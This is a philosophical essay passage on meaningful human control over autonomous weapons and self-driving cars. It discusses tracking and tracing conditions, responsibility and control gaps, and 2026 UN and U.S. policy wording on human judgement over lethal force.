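In 2016 a driver died when his car, which was in autonomous mode, hit a large white truck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the system had misclassified the truck as a piece of sky. The car kept going with a truck across the road, just as it would have if the road had been clear, so it failed to track a fact that gave the driver a very strong reason to stop.

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and found that the system had not been designed to identify trucks crossing the car's path. If so, a better classifier was one possible remedy, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can also satisfy the tracking condition by changing the surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists never enter, and one that can't detect crossing trucks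 might be under control on a motorway without crossings. An army could similarly restrict a drone that recognises only tanks to a desert with nothing else to hit.

Whether the tracing condition failed depends on what the people involved understood. The Board also found that the driver had relied too much on the automation and that its design had allowed him to. If he thought the car would detect any truck, he did not understand its limits. The engineers presumably understood them, but if they considered any crash the driver's responsibility because his instructions told him to watch the road, they did not see themselves as answerable for it.

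If the driver was "in a position to understand" the limits just because he could have read about them, almost every machine on sale satisfies this part of the condition. It seems better to ask what drivers can fairly be expected to understand and do. If a company knows that most drivers stop paying attention after ten minutes, for example, a printed warning won't make them attentive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to study whether drivers are able and motivated to take over when necessary, and to change training and licensing if they are not.

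### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires the machine to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. They may be the operator's, the designer's or the legislator's, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think we have to decide case by case. They say a self-driving car should follow traffic law and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's eccentric reading of the rules. A car that prevents its driver from speeding past a school may therefore be under meaningful human control, though not the driver's.

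More strangely, on this account a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when it doesn't carry out its commander's orders. Suppose a general orders a drone to bomb soldiers who have surrendered, and the drone doesn't, because its designers built it to obey the laws of war. The general has lost control of the drone in the ordinary sense, but it is still under meaningful human control because it responds to the reasons of legislators and designers.

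Suppose an operator sees on her screen that the drone is about to attack farmers, but her commander has locked the controls so that only he can stop it. The drone responds to his reasons but not to hers. Her presence adds nothing to anyone's control, and it would be unfair to blame her for the attack just because she was at the screen.

We can avoid much of the confusion by always specifying who controls what. The general controls where his drone patrols, and the legislators and designers control whether it will attack people who surrender. If it is built not to attack them, they get some of the protection that they get from soldiers who refuse criminal orders. But this protection depends on the designers, who could also have built a drone that obeys the general in everything.

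### Control or good behaviour

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. In their example, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain a military advantage, which she gets. They think the attack meets both conditions, because the weapon responds to her reasons and she understands what she is doing.

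But they also agree with critics that existing robots would not be under meaningful human control if they could start attacks unsupervised on a crowded battlefield, partly because robots cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires. Together, these claims imply that the same weapon can be under meaningful human control when a commander who cares nothing for civilians uses it, but not when a decent commander does.

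A weapon that acts on a wicked commander's reasons can be under meaningful human control, just as a dog that bites every visitor is under control, in a way, if its owner wants every visitor bitten. But the phrase "moral reasons" is then misleading, because the commander's reasons are not morally good. Meaningful human control by itself also doesn't protect civilians from the person who has it.

If the standard instead counted only good reasons, it would rule out every deliberate massacre. But it would also imply that a commander who used a drone to kill exactly the prisoners she wanted dead had lacked control over it, which would be a strange thing to tell a court. I think the standard should describe control, and that armies need separate rules about how they may use it.

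### Responsibility when the standard is not met

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the United Nations talks that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sometimes suggest the same. They compare a system that fails the tracking condition with a person acting under powerful drugs or a phobia, whose behaviour is not under the right kind of rational control.

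One of their own examples counts against this. They observe that if you settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you must accept that others will hold you accountable for the result. Although a coin does not respond to any reasons, you are responsible because you chose to rely on it. An officer who knowingly sends out a drone that can't recognise surrender is responsible for the same reason. The comparison with drugs also works only for people who did not choose to take them.

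A failure of tracing is a better excuse, because it can mean that nobody knew enough, but we still have to ask why nobody did. If Iversen could have learned in an afternoon that the drone recognised only flags, she should have known. If the army gave her no training, whoever sent her out may be to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that their case of the programmers and the commander arguably contains a responsibility gap, but it does so only if nobody involved was negligent.

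Blame should not depend on whether somebody accepts responsibility. If it did, a whole chain of officers could escape blame by agreeing that nobody is at fault for what machines do, much as a warlord might escape it by never believing that anyone may judge him. The requirement that somebody accept responsibility makes more sense as a rule for design and training, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who depend on computers for decisions may feel less responsible for the consequences, and a commander who feels that way will probably check less carefully.

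Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, warns that once machines act too fast for anyone to supervise them, it may also be impossible to prove in court that a commander had the state of mind a crime requires. He therefore wants weapons designed for teamwork between people and machines, and states held to account as well as individuals.

### Gaps in control

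The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that the real danger is a *control gap*, rather than a responsibility gap. In their view, some harm by machines is nobody's fault, and any appropriate blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. A control gap exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable because its control over what it does falls short of the guidance control it ought to imitate.

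Two imaginary armies show the difference between a responsibility gap and a control gap. In the first, a minister takes a bribe to buy drones that wrongly attack people in a tenth of their engagements. The minister is plainly to blame, so there is no responsibility gap. But the drones are far too dangerous, so there is a large control gap, and jailing the minister would not make them any safer. In the second army, the drones make fewer mistakes than any human patrol could, and nobody is to blame for their rare errors. There is no control gap, and it is hard to see what the army should have done differently.

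This seems to me the right priority for anyone deciding whether to deploy a weapon, but an army and the villagers under its drones may disagree about which risks are acceptable. People also want more from control than low risk. Suppose a drone attacks only legitimate targets but can't be recalled for a week, and peace breaks out on the second day. Even if everyone had thought the drone safe before then, the generals would still have lost an important power, the ability to call it back.

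### Taking responsibility first

So far we have asked whether someone had enough control to be responsible. *Responsibility beyond Control* describes people who took responsibility first and then tried to gain the control they needed. Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela committed themselves to correcting injustices that were far beyond their control when they began.

The responsibility they took on is *forward-looking*, meaning that they are obliged to see to it that something happens. Robert Goodin, whom the chapter quotes, thinks people with such an obligation must satisfy themselves that some process will bring the result about, check from time to time that it is still working, and change or replace it if it isn't. They do not have to do everything themselves, and they may have met the obligation even if the result never comes about.

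Suppose Major Sato, who runs a brigade's supplies, discovers that nobody reads the records of its drones. Checking them isn't her job, but she tells the brigadier she will do it from now on. At that point she can't open the files, so she finds an engineer who can. She also arranges tests in the local terrain and obtains the power to ground any drone that behaves oddly. Within a month she has more control over the drones than the officers who launch them, because she took responsibility.

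Nobody could have blamed Sato for not reading the records. According to the chapter, such commitments are often admirable but not required. The same steps would be a duty of the brigade commander's post. But if Sato loses interest after two weeks and tells no one, she may be to blame for a later bombing that reading the records would have prevented, since everybody else thinks she is still reading them. If the brigadier refuses her the power to ground drones, she should make clear that she can't do what she promised.

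### The official wording in late 2026

The 2023 version of the U.S. Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". A weapon should also keep its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it should break off or ask for further instructions. This is close to a tracking condition in which the commander's and operator's reasons count. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to preserve human authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer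 (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

At the United Nations, states discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible agreement. Earlier drafts had required "human judgement and control", but the group changed this to "control and human judgement". Israel's delegate explained that some people might read the old phrase as requiring ongoing human control while a weapon operates, whereas judgement can also be exercised in its design, its settings and the decision to activate it (*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Turkey's delegate put on record that the new words create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control.

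Singapore gave the best argument for this flexibility, which is that a person has no time to intervene meaningfully in an air-defence system when missiles are seconds away. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the general problem a paradox, because people sometimes have to hand control to software to get more control over what happens. A ship's captain who insisted on approving every shot would have less control over whether the ship survives, despite having more control over the gun. The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Bangladesh warned that allowing "indirect" control should not let human involvement become merely remote or procedural.

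The group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the agreed text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. He said its measures for reducing risk are also based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. These omissions matter more than the order of the words, because commanders can hardly judge a weapon's effects in advance if it is unpredictable, and they will have trouble learning from its errors if nobody can trace or explain what it did.

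The text is not a treaty. In November the convention's members gave the experts two more years to work on an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. The ICRC still calls for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

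Under the September wording, a commander in Iversen's position would have to judge beforehand what her drone was likely to do in that region at that time, and take measures to keep its effects within the law. She would not have to watch it or approve each target. If enemy units nearby were collapsing, she would need to know whether the drone could recognise soldiers who had given up, and to keep it away if it couldn't.

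The ICRC doubts that such judgements can be made safely when the targets are people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are surrendering. It proposes banning weapons that the presence of a person can trigger, and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. These objects stay military, unlike a bus that carries troops in the morning and may carry civilians by the afternoon. Under these rules, Iversen could have sent a drone to look for tanks, but not for soldiers on foot.
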